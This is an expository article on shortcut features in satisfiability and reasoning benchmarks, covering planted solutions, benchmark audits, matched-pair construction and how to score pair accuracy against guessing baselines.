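| Features used | Accuracy, 100–325 variables | Accuracy, 375–600 variables |
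|---|---|---|
| Linear-program feature alone | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| With sign imbalance added | 67.0% | 69.6% |
| With eight more features | 69.7% | 72.8% |

Xu and colleagues reduced the method to a single decision tree with three leaves. The tree predicts "unsatisfiable" if the linear-program feature is at or below its average for formulas of that size and the signs are fairly balanced. Otherwise, it predicts "satisfiable". They trained the tree only on 100-variable formulas, yet it was more than 65% accurate at every size up to 600 variables.

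Sign imbalance plausibly makes a formula easier to satisfy, because setting a mostly positive variable to true satisfies most of its clauses. But the tree's predictions were right only about half the time on formulas with unbalanced signs, compared with 70–80% on those with balanced signs, so the feature was useful mainly for recognising unsatisfiable formulas.

Cameron, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning*, did better with neural networks trained on the formulas themselves, without hand-made features. They used exactly 5,000 satisfiable and 5,000 unsatisfiable formulas at each of 11 sizes. Their two best designs averaged about 79% accuracy over all sizes, compared with 73% for decision forests. At 600 variables, the best result was 83.7%. One network trained only on 100-variable formulas, which a solver finishes in milliseconds,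 reached 80.9% on 600-variable formulas.

The small tree is a shortcut, since it never looks for a solution or a contradiction. What the neural networks compute is less clear, and some of them may do a little solving. Xu and colleagues describe even their own classifier as a simple approximate solver. Either way, a score of 70% or 80% on an evenly split test at the threshold doesn't show that a model has worked out whether any particular formula is satisfiable.

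### Two ways to sample the same problems

Experiments with BERT by Zhang, Li and colleagues show what a model can learn from features like these. Their problems, called SimpleLogic, are about a person named Alice and use 5 to 30 adjectives, which have no meaning beyond the rules. Each problem lists some facts, such as that Alice is smart, and some rules with one to three conditions, such as "If smart and cautious, sad." The model must decide whether the facts and rules prove that another adjective applies to Alice, which takes up to six steps of reasoning.

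Sampling uniformly from all such problems would give a poor dataset, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The researchers used two other methods:

- **Rule-first sampling** chooses the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, then draws the facts, the rules and the question at random. A program works out the label by applying the rules until nothing new follows.
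- **Label-first sampling** begins by marking each adjective as true or false, then draws facts and rules that agree with those marks. If "sad" is false, for example, the generator can't include a rule that derives "sad" from conditions that are all true.

Both methods can produce every problem in the range. For each method, the researchers generated 80,000 problems at each number of reasoning steps from 0 to 6 and set some aside for testing. They also trained BERT on a mixture of problems from both methods. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent by number of steps.

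| Training problems | Test problems | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
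| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-first, altered | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

BERT did almost perfectly on new problems from the sampling method it was trained on and much worse on problems from the other. In the fourth row, accuracy is lowest at two steps and then rises. If BERT had learned to chain rules and its only weakness were long chains, six-step problems should have been the hardest. Training on both methods didn't help much. When the researchers altered label-first sampling slightly, so that problems tended to have more alternative proofs, this model's accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2%.

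### Why the number of rules predicts the label

The number of rules partly explains the correlation, since extra rules can only make a statement easier to prove. Clause density works similarly in 3-SAT, where an extra clause can rule out solutions but never create one. The correlation therefore comes from the logic, not from a poorly designed generator. Zhang, Li and colleagues found it in both of their datasets and under uniform sampling, and they expect it in any dataset whose designer hasn't deliberately removed it.

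The number of facts predicts the label for the same reason. The average number of conditions per rule also predicts it, but in the opposite direction, because a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one.

The researchers tried removing the correlation between the number of rules and the label. At each rule count, they discarded problems with the more common label until the two labels were equally frequent. This discards most of the problems when the labels are very uneven. For instance, only 339 of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules would remain. To keep the same spread of rule counts and the same total number of problems, they had to generate ten times as many, about 5.6 million. They balanced only problems with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the dataset, because going up to 110 rules would have required more than 100 times the original number.

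Balancing showed that BERT had been using the number of rules as a shortcut. On six-step problems, the original BERT scored 95.5% on ordinary rule-first problems but 88.3% on balanced ones. A BERT trained on balanced problems scored 94.4% on the balanced test. It also did better than the original on label-first problems, scoring 68.1% compared with 57.3%, but this is still far below the accuracy of a model that had learned the rules of logic.

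Balancing several features together quickly becomes expensive:

| Problems with these features | Share provable | Times as many problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, average rule length 2.65–2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| The same, with 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

In the last group, only 0.9% of problems are unprovable, but a balanced set needs 50%, so the factor is about 55. These factors are minimums, because each row covers only one combination of values and other combinations may be more uneven.

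Having to discard problems matters most for training data. A test needs far fewer problems, so its designer could discard many more. The bigger obstacle for a test is that nobody can list all the features to balance, since any combination of features is also a feature. Even in principle, a designer could not balance every computable property, because the correct label is itself one of them.

### Traces of a planted solution

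Features like the number of rules come from the logic, but generators can add others. One common source is planting, a way to produce large satisfiable formulas without a solver. The generator picks an assignment, *A*, then draws random clauses and rejects any that *A* violates. The finished formula is therefore satisfiable, since *A* satisfies every clause.

The rejections bias the signs of the literals toward *A*. Under *A*, each of a clause's three literals is true or false, which gives eight equally likely patterns. Rejection removes only the pattern with three false literals. The remaining seven patterns contain 21 literals, of which 12 are true, so each literal agrees with *A* with probability 12/21, or 4/7, instead of 1/2.

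A model can detect this without being given *A*. At a density of 4.26, a variable appears about 13 times. On average, about 7.3 of those appearances agree in sign with *A*, compared with 6.4 in an ordinary random formula. The difference is too small to see in one variable, but it adds up over hundreds of them and raises the sign imbalance of the whole formula. If a test takes its satisfiable formulas from a planting generator and its unsatisfiable ones from ordinary random 3-SAT, counting signs will help to separate them even if the labels are split evenly.

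Planting also favours formulas with many solutions, as *Super Strong ETH is False for Random k-SAT* notes. Planting can generate a formula from any of its solutions, so a formula with 1,000 solutions is 1,000 times as likely to appear as a formula of the same size with only one.

In *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, Achlioptas, Jia and Moore suggest fixing this by having the generator also reject clauses violated by the complement of *A*, the assignment that reverses every value. This removes the pattern with three true literals. Of the 18 literals in the remaining six patterns, nine are true, so the probability that a literal is true returns to 1/2.

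The repair made the formulas much harder for several solvers. At densities from 20 to 60, zChaff needed 100 to 100,000 times fewer branches on formulas with one planted solution than on ordinary random formulas, which are almost certainly unsatisfiable at those densities. Formulas with a planted pair were nearly as hard as the ordinary ones. Below the threshold, the local-search program WalkSAT took the same time on formulas with a planted pair as on ordinary random formulas. All three types were about equally hard for another solver, Satz, because it tries values in a fixed order and so isn't guided towards a planted solution.

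The repaired formulas still carry some trace of *A*. In an ordinary random clause, two given literals match under *A* (both true or both false) half the time. In the repaired formulas, they match in only two of the six patterns, or a third of the time. The bias is now in pairs of literals rather than single ones, which makes it harder to detect. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2013) classifies planted formulas by the size of the smallest group of literals that shows such a dependence. This size affects how many clauses an efficient algorithm needs to recover the hidden solution. Work on better-hidden solutions continues, for example in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (2026).

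### Generators that produce only one label

The leak is larger when each generator produces only one label, as in the 2-SAT benchmark by Es-sebbani and colleagues. Drawing half of the test from the cycle family, the only unsatisfiable one, would split the labels evenly, but a model that recognised the families would still score 100%.

Sign imbalance alone distinguishes many of the formula families. In a cycle without filler clauses, every variable appears equally often with and without negation, so the imbalance is exactly 0. In the four-clause formula from the first section, for example, *a* appears twice with each sign, and *b* and *c* appear once with each. In a bridge formula, almost every variable appears with only one sign, so the imbalance is close to 1. Backbone formulas have an imbalance between these values or near 1, depending on how many variables belong to the backbone. The free-variable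 family is the only other family with an imbalance of 0, and its paired clauses distinguish it from a long cycle.

Adding filler clauses would obscure these numbers without removing their cause. A more reliable remedy is to make each generator produce both labels by nearly the same steps. PetriBench's deadlock task does this by changing only the order in which processes pick up resources.

### Auditing a benchmark before release

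Designers can't anticipate every leak, but they can train a classifier to detect them. Some audits give the classifier surface features, such as sign counts, and others give it only part of each item, as the hypothesis-only baselines did. If the classifier beats chance on items it hasn't seen, the labels can be predicted to some extent without the intended reasoning.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that designers should run such audits on the items they plan to release. Their examples are tests in which a model answers questions about images or videos. They divide the test into five parts, train a language model on the text and answers of four parts, and score it on the fifth, without ever showing it the images or videos. They do this five times, so every question gets a score from a model that was not trained on it.

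They compare this score with the score of the same model, Qwen2-7B, without the training. Training raised the score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding built from templates, where the answer to more than half of the counting questions was "2". It raised the score by 13.1 points on CV-Bench, which was also built from templates. It did not raise the score on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. GPT-4o probably used knowledge it already had rather than patterns in the test.

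Comparing scores before and after training can reveal problems that don't show up when testing only an untrained model. Without images, Qwen2-7B scored about 25% before training on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two benchmarks looked equally safe from shortcuts. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

For generated logic problems, designers could train the classifier on fresh items as well, since these are easy to produce. That would reveal flaws in the generator, while an audit of the released items could also catch accidents of the particular selection. Two precautions from Brown and colleagues apply here. First, no feature may depend on the tested item's own label, which would rule out the number of solutions, for example. Second, related items should stay in the same part of the data. In the 2-SAT benchmark, all six wordings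 of a formula would have to stay together, or the classifier could memorize the formula.

Designers can then rewrite or remove the items that are easiest for the classifier. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. This lowered the score of a model trained on similar questions from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video, which widened the gap between the two scores. Removing the same number of questions at random didn't widen it. But the filters removed 85.7% of one type of question and 2.3% of another, and Brown and colleagues didn't repeat the audit on the questions that were left.

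### What an audit can't settle

An audit that finds no shortcuts doesn't show that a test has none, because a better classifier might find one. Cameron and colleagues' best network reached 83.7% on evenly split formulas, but a convolutional network, a type often used for images, never got above 50.5% on the same formulas. A designer who had tried only the convolutional network would have concluded that the formulas had no shortcuts. Brown and colleagues point out that partial-input audits also can't detect a shortcut that involves the missing part of the input.

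An audit can find a shortcut without showing that a particular language model uses it. The classifier learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled items, while a language model usually sees none from the test. The model may never have learned that balanced signs suggest an unsatisfiable formula, and it is unlikely to solve a linear program to make a guess. For logic problems, a classifier given the whole item may also have learned to do some of the reasoning.

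To find out whether a model relies on a feature, a researcher has to change how that feature relates to the label and see whether accuracy falls. Zhang, Li and colleagues did this for one feature by testing BERT on problems with balanced rule counts. Matched pairs extend the idea by reversing a problem's label while keeping nearly all its features the same.

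## How do matched pairs remove the class prior?

The four-clause formula from the first section becomes one member of a matched pair if you change a single literal in its last clause, which reverses its label:

- Unsatisfiable: (not a or b), (not b or not a), (a or c), (not c or a)
- Satisfiable: (not a or b), (not b or not a), (a or c), (not c or not a)

In the second formula, the first two clauses still force *a* to be false. The third clause then forces *c* to be true, and the new last clause holds because *a* is false. So "*a* false, *c* true" is a witness whatever the value of *b*.

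The two formulas have the same numbers of variables, clauses and literals, so their clause density is the same. Each clause also contains the same variables in both formulas.

### Why shared features can't help

If a model's answer is determined entirely by features that both members of a matched pair share, the model gives the same answer for both. Their labels are opposite, so exactly one of the two answers is right.

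This happens in every pair, so the model's accuracy on the whole test is exactly 50%, and it never gets both members of a pair right. The simplest such model uses no features and always answers "satisfiable". Guessing at random doesn't raise average accuracy either. If the model answers "satisfiable" with probability *p* for each member, it gets *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 of them right on average.

Matched pairs split the labels evenly over the whole test and also among the problems with any given clause density, number of variables, or value of another feature that the two problems in a pair share. They balance all of these shared features at once, including those the designer never thought of. Zhang, Li and colleagues had to generate ten times as many problems to balance the number of rules alone.

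The proof says nothing about features that differ between the members, however slightly, and those can still leak the label.

### Pairs in tests of language and images

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern used this argument before modern language models existed. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, they proposed testing machines with pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words. For example, the machine reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and must say what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random.

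*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives an early form of the proof. A clue that doesn't depend on the changed word points to the same noun in both sentences, so it is wrong for one of them. Always choosing the most recently mentioned noun, for instance, is right exactly half the time.

In a 2016 contest based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, no system did much better than chance. By November 2019, a system had reached 90.1% on a standard set of 273 sentences. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped propose the challenge, concluded that solving it doesn't show that a system can reason with common sense.

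One weakness is that the changed word can itself be a clue. Levesque and colleagues warned about sentences like "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast." Racecars are associated with speed in text, so a program could choose the racecar for "fast" and the bus for "slow" without working out which vehicle passed the other. They suggested replacing the racecar with a delivery truck.

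Another weakness was the scoring, which gave credit for each sentence separately. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, gave credit only when a model got both sentences in a pair right, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. With this scoring, RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, fell from 89.7% to 79.4% on the original challenge and from 71.5% to 58.5% on WinoGrande, a larger dataset written by crowd workers.

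They also cut each sentence down to the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". The model still got 64.9% of the original challenge's sentences right, and both sentences right in 33.9% of the pairs. A model that ignored the changed word would have got no pair right, so some of the changed words must have been clues, like "fast".

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, applied the idea to questions about photographs. In their starting dataset, 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes". Making "yes" and "no" equally common overall would have left that clue in place, because a model could still use the wording of each question. So they showed crowd workers a photo's question and answer and 24 similar photos, and asked them to pick one of these photos for which the question made sense but had a different answer.

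The workers found no suitable photo for 22% of the questions, and about 9% of the new photos had the same answer as the old one. The pairing still lowered the score of a model that saw only the questions from 48.2% to 41.4%, and the score of the best model that also saw the photos from 60.4% to 54.2%. The question-only score is still fairly high because such a model can get one photo in each pair right.

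*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) makes pairs by negating the claim in an argument. Each item in the dataset has a claim, a reason and two possible linking assumptions, and the model must pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. For example, "People can choose not to use Google" supports "Google is not a harmful monopoly" if other search engines don't redirect to Google. If they all do, the reason supports the opposite claim. Negating the claim therefore makes the other assumption correct.

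BERT's best score on the original test was 77%, three points below the average for people without training. But it scored 71% when given only the two assumptions. The word "not" was one clue, because when it appeared in only one of the two assumptions, that assumption was correct 61% of the time.

Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the original items and tested it on both the original and negated versions. It scored 50% on average and 53% at best. When they included negated items in the training data, BERT did better than chance again. They attribute this to word patterns that link claims to assumptions. Such patterns can remain after pairing because the claim differs between the two versions.

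Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extended the method to ten existing datasets. Experts on each dataset made small edits to test items that usually changed the correct answer, such as turning a negative film review into a positive one. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. The researchers didn't look at models' answers while editing, to avoid tailoring the edits to one model's mistakes. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes.

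All ten models did worse on the edited items, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. To check whether the edited items were harder, the researchers themselves answered items from four of the datasets. The table gives scores in percent on each dataset's usual measure. "Whole set right" is the share of contrast sets in which the model got every item right, including the original.

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, whole set right | People, original | People, edited |
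|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what a text refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

People's scores fell much less than the models' did, although their 6.8-point drop on Quoref suggests that some of those edits made the questions harder. Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets can reveal a model's failures but can't confirm that it has an ability, because nobody can write every possible edit of an item.

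They advise against automating the edits, because a program that could reliably change the correct answer would usually have to be able to do the task. Satisfiability is an exception because it has exact solvers.

### How NeuroSAT's pairs work

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained a neural network called NeuroSAT to predict whether formulas are satisfiable. They knew that crude statistics can predict the labels perfectly in some collections of formulas, and they wanted to force the network to learn something more useful. Their generator builds each pair as follows:

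1. Choose a clause length at random, with an average of a little over four literals.
2. Choose that many different variables and negate each with probability 1/2.
3. Add the clause to the formula and run the solver MiniSat.
4. If the formula is still satisfiable, return to step 1. Otherwise, keep it as the unsatisfiable member.
5. Copy the formula and negate one literal in the last clause to get the satisfiable member.

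The final step, negating one literal in the last clause, always makes the formula satisfiable. Before the generator added that clause, the formula had at least one solution. The full formula is unsatisfiable, so every such solution must make all the literals in the last clause false. Negating any one of them therefore makes the clause true under that solution.

A formula with 40 variables has almost 200 clauses on average, and the two formulas in a pair differ in one literal out of roughly a thousand. The researchers first tried an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads its input in sequence. Its accuracy never rose above 50%, even on the formulas it was trained on.

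NeuroSAT instead passes information between literals and the clauses that contain them. It classified 85% of new formulas correctly, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. For 70% of the satisfiable formulas, Selsam and colleagues could read a satisfying assignment from the network's internal state. The network seems to have learned to search for solutions and to answer "unsatisfiable" until it found one. The recovered assignments are much better evidence of solving than the accuracy alone, because a network that only counted features would have no assignment to read out.

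### Repairing an unsatisfiable formula

Zhang, Chen and Chen made pairs for language models from the unsatisfiable low-density formulas described in the previous section. The researchers tried up to three kinds of edit on each formula, in this order, and stopped when MiniSat found the result satisfiable:

1. Flip one literal in a randomly chosen clause, for example from *x* to *not x*.
2. Replace one literal with another variable, keeping the clause the same length.
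3. Delete one clause.

Every formula has a satisfiable partner with the same variables and a density that differs by at most 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of variables.

NeuroSAT's generator edits the last clause it added, because that clause caused the contradiction. In a finished formula, most clauses may be the wrong ones to edit. The right ones are easiest to identify using a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a group of clauses that are unsatisfiable together but become satisfiable if you remove any one of them.

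Every unsatisfiable formula contains at least one such subset. You can find one by deleting clauses for as long as the rest stays unsatisfiable. The four-clause formula is its own minimal unsatisfiable subset, but larger formulas can contain many.

If some minimal unsatisfiable subset doesn't contain the clause *C*, editing *C* leaves that subset unchanged, so the formula stays unsatisfiable. A single edit to *C* can therefore make the formula satisfiable only if *C* is in every minimal unsatisfiable subset. For example, if you combine the four-clause formula with a copy of itself that uses *d*, *e* and *f*, no single edit can make the result satisfiable, because the two contradictions have no clause in common.

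The converse also holds. If *C* lies in every minimal unsatisfiable subset, the other clauses contain no such subset, so they have a solution. That solution violates only *C*, and flipping any literal in *C* repairs the formula for the same reason as in NeuroSAT's procedure. Wherever deleting a clause repairs the formula, flipping one of its literals does too, so a designer never needs to delete a clause.

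### Pairs come from barely unsatisfiable formulas

This means that a formula can enter a pair only if some assignment satisfies all of its clauses except one. Such formulas are barely unsatisfiable, and they become rare as the density rises. By the same kind of calculation as for the average number of solutions, the average number of assignments that violate exactly one of a random 3-SAT formula's *L* clauses is

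2^*N* × *L* × (1/8) × (7/8)^(*L* − 1)

With 75 variables and a density of 6, this average is about 0.02, so at most about one formula in 50 has such an assignment. Almost all formulas at that density are unsatisfiable, but hardly any of them could be part of a pair. At a density of 4, the average is in the millions. A high average doesn't guarantee that every formula has such an assignment, but it makes it more plausible that Zhang, Chen and Chen could repair all of theirs.

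The satisfiable members are unusual too, because the variables in the edited clause belong to the formula's backbone. Before the edit, every solution to the other clauses violates *C*, so all these solutions give the variables in *C* the same values. After a flip, they are exactly the solutions of the whole formula. In the four-clause pair, *a* must be false and *c* must be true, while *b* can be either.

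A model's score on pairs therefore measures its performance near the boundary between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. The model may do better on formulas with many separate contradictions, where finding any one is enough to show that the formula is unsatisfiable, or on formulas with many very different solutions.

### What can still reveal the label

A flip changes the number of positive literals by one. In the four-clause pair, the unsatisfiable member has four positive and four negative literals. The satisfiable member has three positive and five negative, and *a* appears once without negation and three times with it. A model that answered "unsatisfiable" whenever the two counts were equal, and "satisfiable" otherwise, would get both members right without solving either one.

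In the 2-SAT benchmark by Es-sebbani and colleagues, flipping a literal in a cycle formula always upsets the formula's balance, so the same rule would work for every pair made this way.

This leak is much weaker in random formulas. With 25 variables and a density of 4, each variable appears about 12 times, and one flip changes the sign imbalance, which runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.007 at most. Unrelated random formulas of this size typically differ by several times as much, so the change is hard to detect in a formula seen alone. It would be easier to detect if a model saw both members of a pair together, which is one reason to put them in separate prompts.

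Deleting a clause can reveal the label more obviously, because it changes the clause count. With 50 variables and densities from 3.5 to 4.0 in steps of 0.1, the original formulas have 175, 180, 185, 190, 195 or 200 clauses. A formula with 199 clauses must have lost one, so it is satisfiable. The size of the problem depends on how many pairs come from deletions, and a designer can avoid it by using only flips.

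NeuroSAT's generator always edits the last clause, which can also help a model. The position is the same in both members, so it can't reveal the label by itself, but a model can learn which clause to check. Solutions tend to give each variable the value that matches its more common sign. In the unsatisfiable member, every solution to the earlier clauses makes all the literals in the last clause false, so those literals tend to have the less common signs. In the satisfiable member, one of those literals has its sign reversed. A model could probably beat chance by comparing the signs in the last clause with those in the rest of the formula.

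NeuroSAT can't do this because it ignores the order of the clauses. A language model reads the clauses in order, so a designer who uses this procedure for one should shuffle them.

Matched pairs may not prevent memorisation if the edit falls within a recognisable pattern. In another experiment, Selsam and colleagues placed one of three fixed contradictions, each with three to nine clauses, in every unsatisfiable formula. Its satisfiable partner was identical except that one literal was negated. A network with NeuroSAT's design reached 100% accuracy on new pairs, apparently by recognising the three contradictions. The researchers found no evidence that it had learned a general way to prove formulas unsatisfiable.

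Both pairing procedures also edit in only one direction, from unsatisfiable to satisfiable, so any trace of editing predicts the label "satisfiable". For example, a careless replacement might repeat a variable within a clause, which the original generator never does. To remove this link, a designer could start half of the pairs from satisfiable formulas. Alternatively, the designer could make a flip in the unsatisfiable member too and use the solver to check that it stays unsatisfiable.

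Keeping both members of a pair in the same data split is especially important when an audit uses a trained classifier. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a classifier that memorizes formulas will tend to give the second the label of the first, which is always wrong. Its score could then fall below 50% and hide a real leak.

### Results on 3-SAT and 2-SAT pairs

Zhang, Chen and Chen tested language models on 70 pairs of 3-SAT formulas at each size. They measured pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model got both formulas right, and called it the Accurate Differentiation Rate.

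They describe pair accuracy as close to 1 for the smallest formulas. This can't be true of every model, because a model can't get a pair right without getting its unsatisfiable member right, and they found that performance on unsatisfiable formulas varied widely at 5 and 10 variables. All the models were nearly perfect on satisfiable formulas of those sizes.

On problems with 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 had an ordinary accuracy of around 50%. Pair accuracy separated the models better. It was mostly below 0.2 for models that don't reason at length before answering, and generally higher for reasoning models. Independent coin flips would score 0.25, so a score below 0.2 suggests that a model often gave the same answer to both members of a pair. This fits the bias towards "satisfiable" that the researchers found in their earlier experiments.

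GPT-5 scored 0.79 at 25 variables. With only 70 pairs, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.68 to 0.87, but even the lower end is far above what the other kinds of model scored. In an extra run at 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 0.35, though most of its attempts timed out.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 2-SAT, which is easier to solve, using 70 pairs at each of five sizes from 5 to 50 variables. GPT-5 was tested only on formulas with 10 or more variables, and its pair accuracy stayed high. DeepSeek's reasoning model did well on small formulas but dipped at 25 variables. Claude Opus 4 got almost no pairs right beyond 10 variables, because it increasingly called unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable.

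GPT-5 did better on 2-SAT, where it could read formulas of similar form and detect the effect of a small edit. This suggests that its errors on 3-SAT came largely from the harder search. The comparison isn't exact, because 3-SAT formulas with the same number of variables also have longer clauses and usually many more of them.

GPT-5 was the newest model in these experiments. No paired satisfiability results for later models seem to have appeared, so the sizes at which pair accuracy fell may not be the limits of current models.

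## How should answers to matched pairs be scored?

Pair accuracy is easy to misread because different ways of guessing get different scores. Flipping a fair coin for each formula gets 25% of pairs right on average, and always answering "satisfiable" gets none right, although neither method can tell the two formulas apart.

When a model gives a verdict on each member of a pair, there are four possible outcomes:

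- **Both right.**
- **Both called satisfiable**, so only the satisfiable member is right.
- **Both called unsatisfiable**, so only the unsatisfiable member is right.
- **Reversed.** The model calls the satisfiable formula unsatisfiable and the unsatisfiable one satisfiable, so both verdicts are wrong.

### Scores and their limits

Let *s* be a model's accuracy on the satisfiable formulas and *u* its accuracy on the unsatisfiable ones. Neither means much alone because of verdict bias. Mean accuracy, (*s* + *u*)/2, equals ordinary accuracy on complete pairs, and guessing scores 0.5 on average, whatever the guesser's bias.

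The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between verdicts and labels, with "satisfiable" coded as 1 and "unsatisfiable" as 0. It runs from −1 to 1. On matched pairs, the general formula simplifies to

(*s* + *u* − 1) / √(1 − (*s* − *u*)²)

The coefficient is undefined if a model gives the same verdict every time, because the formula becomes 0/0. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) show in *Performance metrics in machine learning* that the library scikit-learn returns 0 in this case, which looks the same as a real correlation of zero.

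Pair accuracy is always defined, but *s* and *u* don't fully determine it. It can't be higher than either of them. It also can't be lower than *s* + *u* − 1, the value it takes when the model never gets both members of a pair wrong:

max(0, *s* + *u* − 1) ≤ pair accuracy ≤ min(*s*, *u*)

Jiang and Zhai prove that every value in this range is possible. Their proof is for two wordings of the same problem, but the same algebra applies to matched pairs. The range is narrow when a model is nearly perfect on one label. NeuroSAT classified 73% of satisfiable and 96% of unsatisfiable formulas correctly, so its pair accuracy is between 69% and 73%. If a model is 50% accurate on each label, its pair accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

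Its exact value depends on how often the model's correct answers fall in the same pairs:

pair accuracy = *s* × *u* + covariance

The covariance is zero if getting one member right is unrelated to getting the other right, and positive if the model tends to get both right or both wrong. It is negative if the model tends to give both members the same verdict, because one of those verdicts must be wrong.

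### Three guessers and a partly competent model

The table gives these scores for four predictors. Zhang, Chen and Chen use the last one to show how mean accuracy can look better than pair accuracy.

| Predictor | *s* | *u* | Mean accuracy | Matthews correlation | Pair accuracy | Reversed | Pair accuracy minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
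| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coin that says "satisfiable" 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Right on all satisfiable and 60% of unsatisfiable members | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

A guesser that says "satisfiable" with probability *q* is right on a satisfiable formula with probability *q* and on an unsatisfiable one with probability 1 − *q*. Its pair accuracy is therefore *q*(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 0.5 and falls to zero as *q* approaches 0 or 1. Two models with no ability can score 0.25 and 0.09 solely because their biases differ.

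A real model's *q* may vary from pair to pair. If the model can't tell the members of a pair apart, *q* is still the same for both, so the expected score is at most 0.25. This limit assumes that the two formulas are in separate prompts. If a model were shown both together and told that exactly one was satisfiable, it could pick one at random and get about half the pairs right.

### Subtracting the reversed pairs

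A model that can't distinguish the two members of a pair is as likely to reverse their answers as to get both right. Subtracting the number of reversed pairs from the number of correct pairs therefore removes what the model gains by guessing.

To calculate the result, note that *s* is the share of pairs with both members right plus the share with both called satisfiable. Similarly, *u* is the share with both right plus the share with both called unsatisfiable. Adding *s* and *u* counts the correct pairs twice and leaves out the reversed ones. Since the four shares add up to 1,

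pair accuracy − share reversed = *s* + *u* − 1

The right-hand side is known as Youden's J, or informedness. It is zero for all three guessers in the table. *Evaluation* (2020) interprets it as the probability that a prediction is informed rather than due to chance.

For example, suppose two models each solve 20% of the pairs and guess on the rest. Both have a J of 0.20, but the one that guesses like a fair coin has a pair accuracy of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40, while the one that says "satisfiable" on 90% of its guesses has a pair accuracy of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.27.

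J is also just twice the mean accuracy minus 1. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, use this equivalence when recommending either measure for choosing language models to grade other models' outputs. So after this correction, the score no longer depends on which answers belong to the same pair. Pairing is still useful because it gives the two members nearly identical features, and because the four outcomes show how a model fails. Pair accuracy itself combines two things:

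pair accuracy = ½ × (share of pairs with two different verdicts + J)

A model can therefore raise its pair accuracy by varying its verdicts more, even if it is no better at identifying which formula has which label.

### Rankings that change after the correction

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) found that this makes a practical difference in security analysis. They tested 68 language models on 1,000 pairs of program functions, each pair containing a function with a security flaw and the same function after programmers had fixed it. Sixty-five of the models had lower pair accuracy than a fair coin would have had. For 37 of the 68, the 95% interval for pair accuracy minus the rate of reversed pairs included zero.

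| Model | Both right | Reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 1.9% | 15.8 points |

The much smaller Qwen model has higher pair accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.8 scores higher once you subtract the reversed pairs. When Claude gave two different verdicts for a pair, both were correct about 90% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen.

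The F1 score was even less useful here. F1 combines the share of flawed functions that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A program that flags everything gets 0.67. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both functions in a pair, and only 0.16 with pair accuracy.

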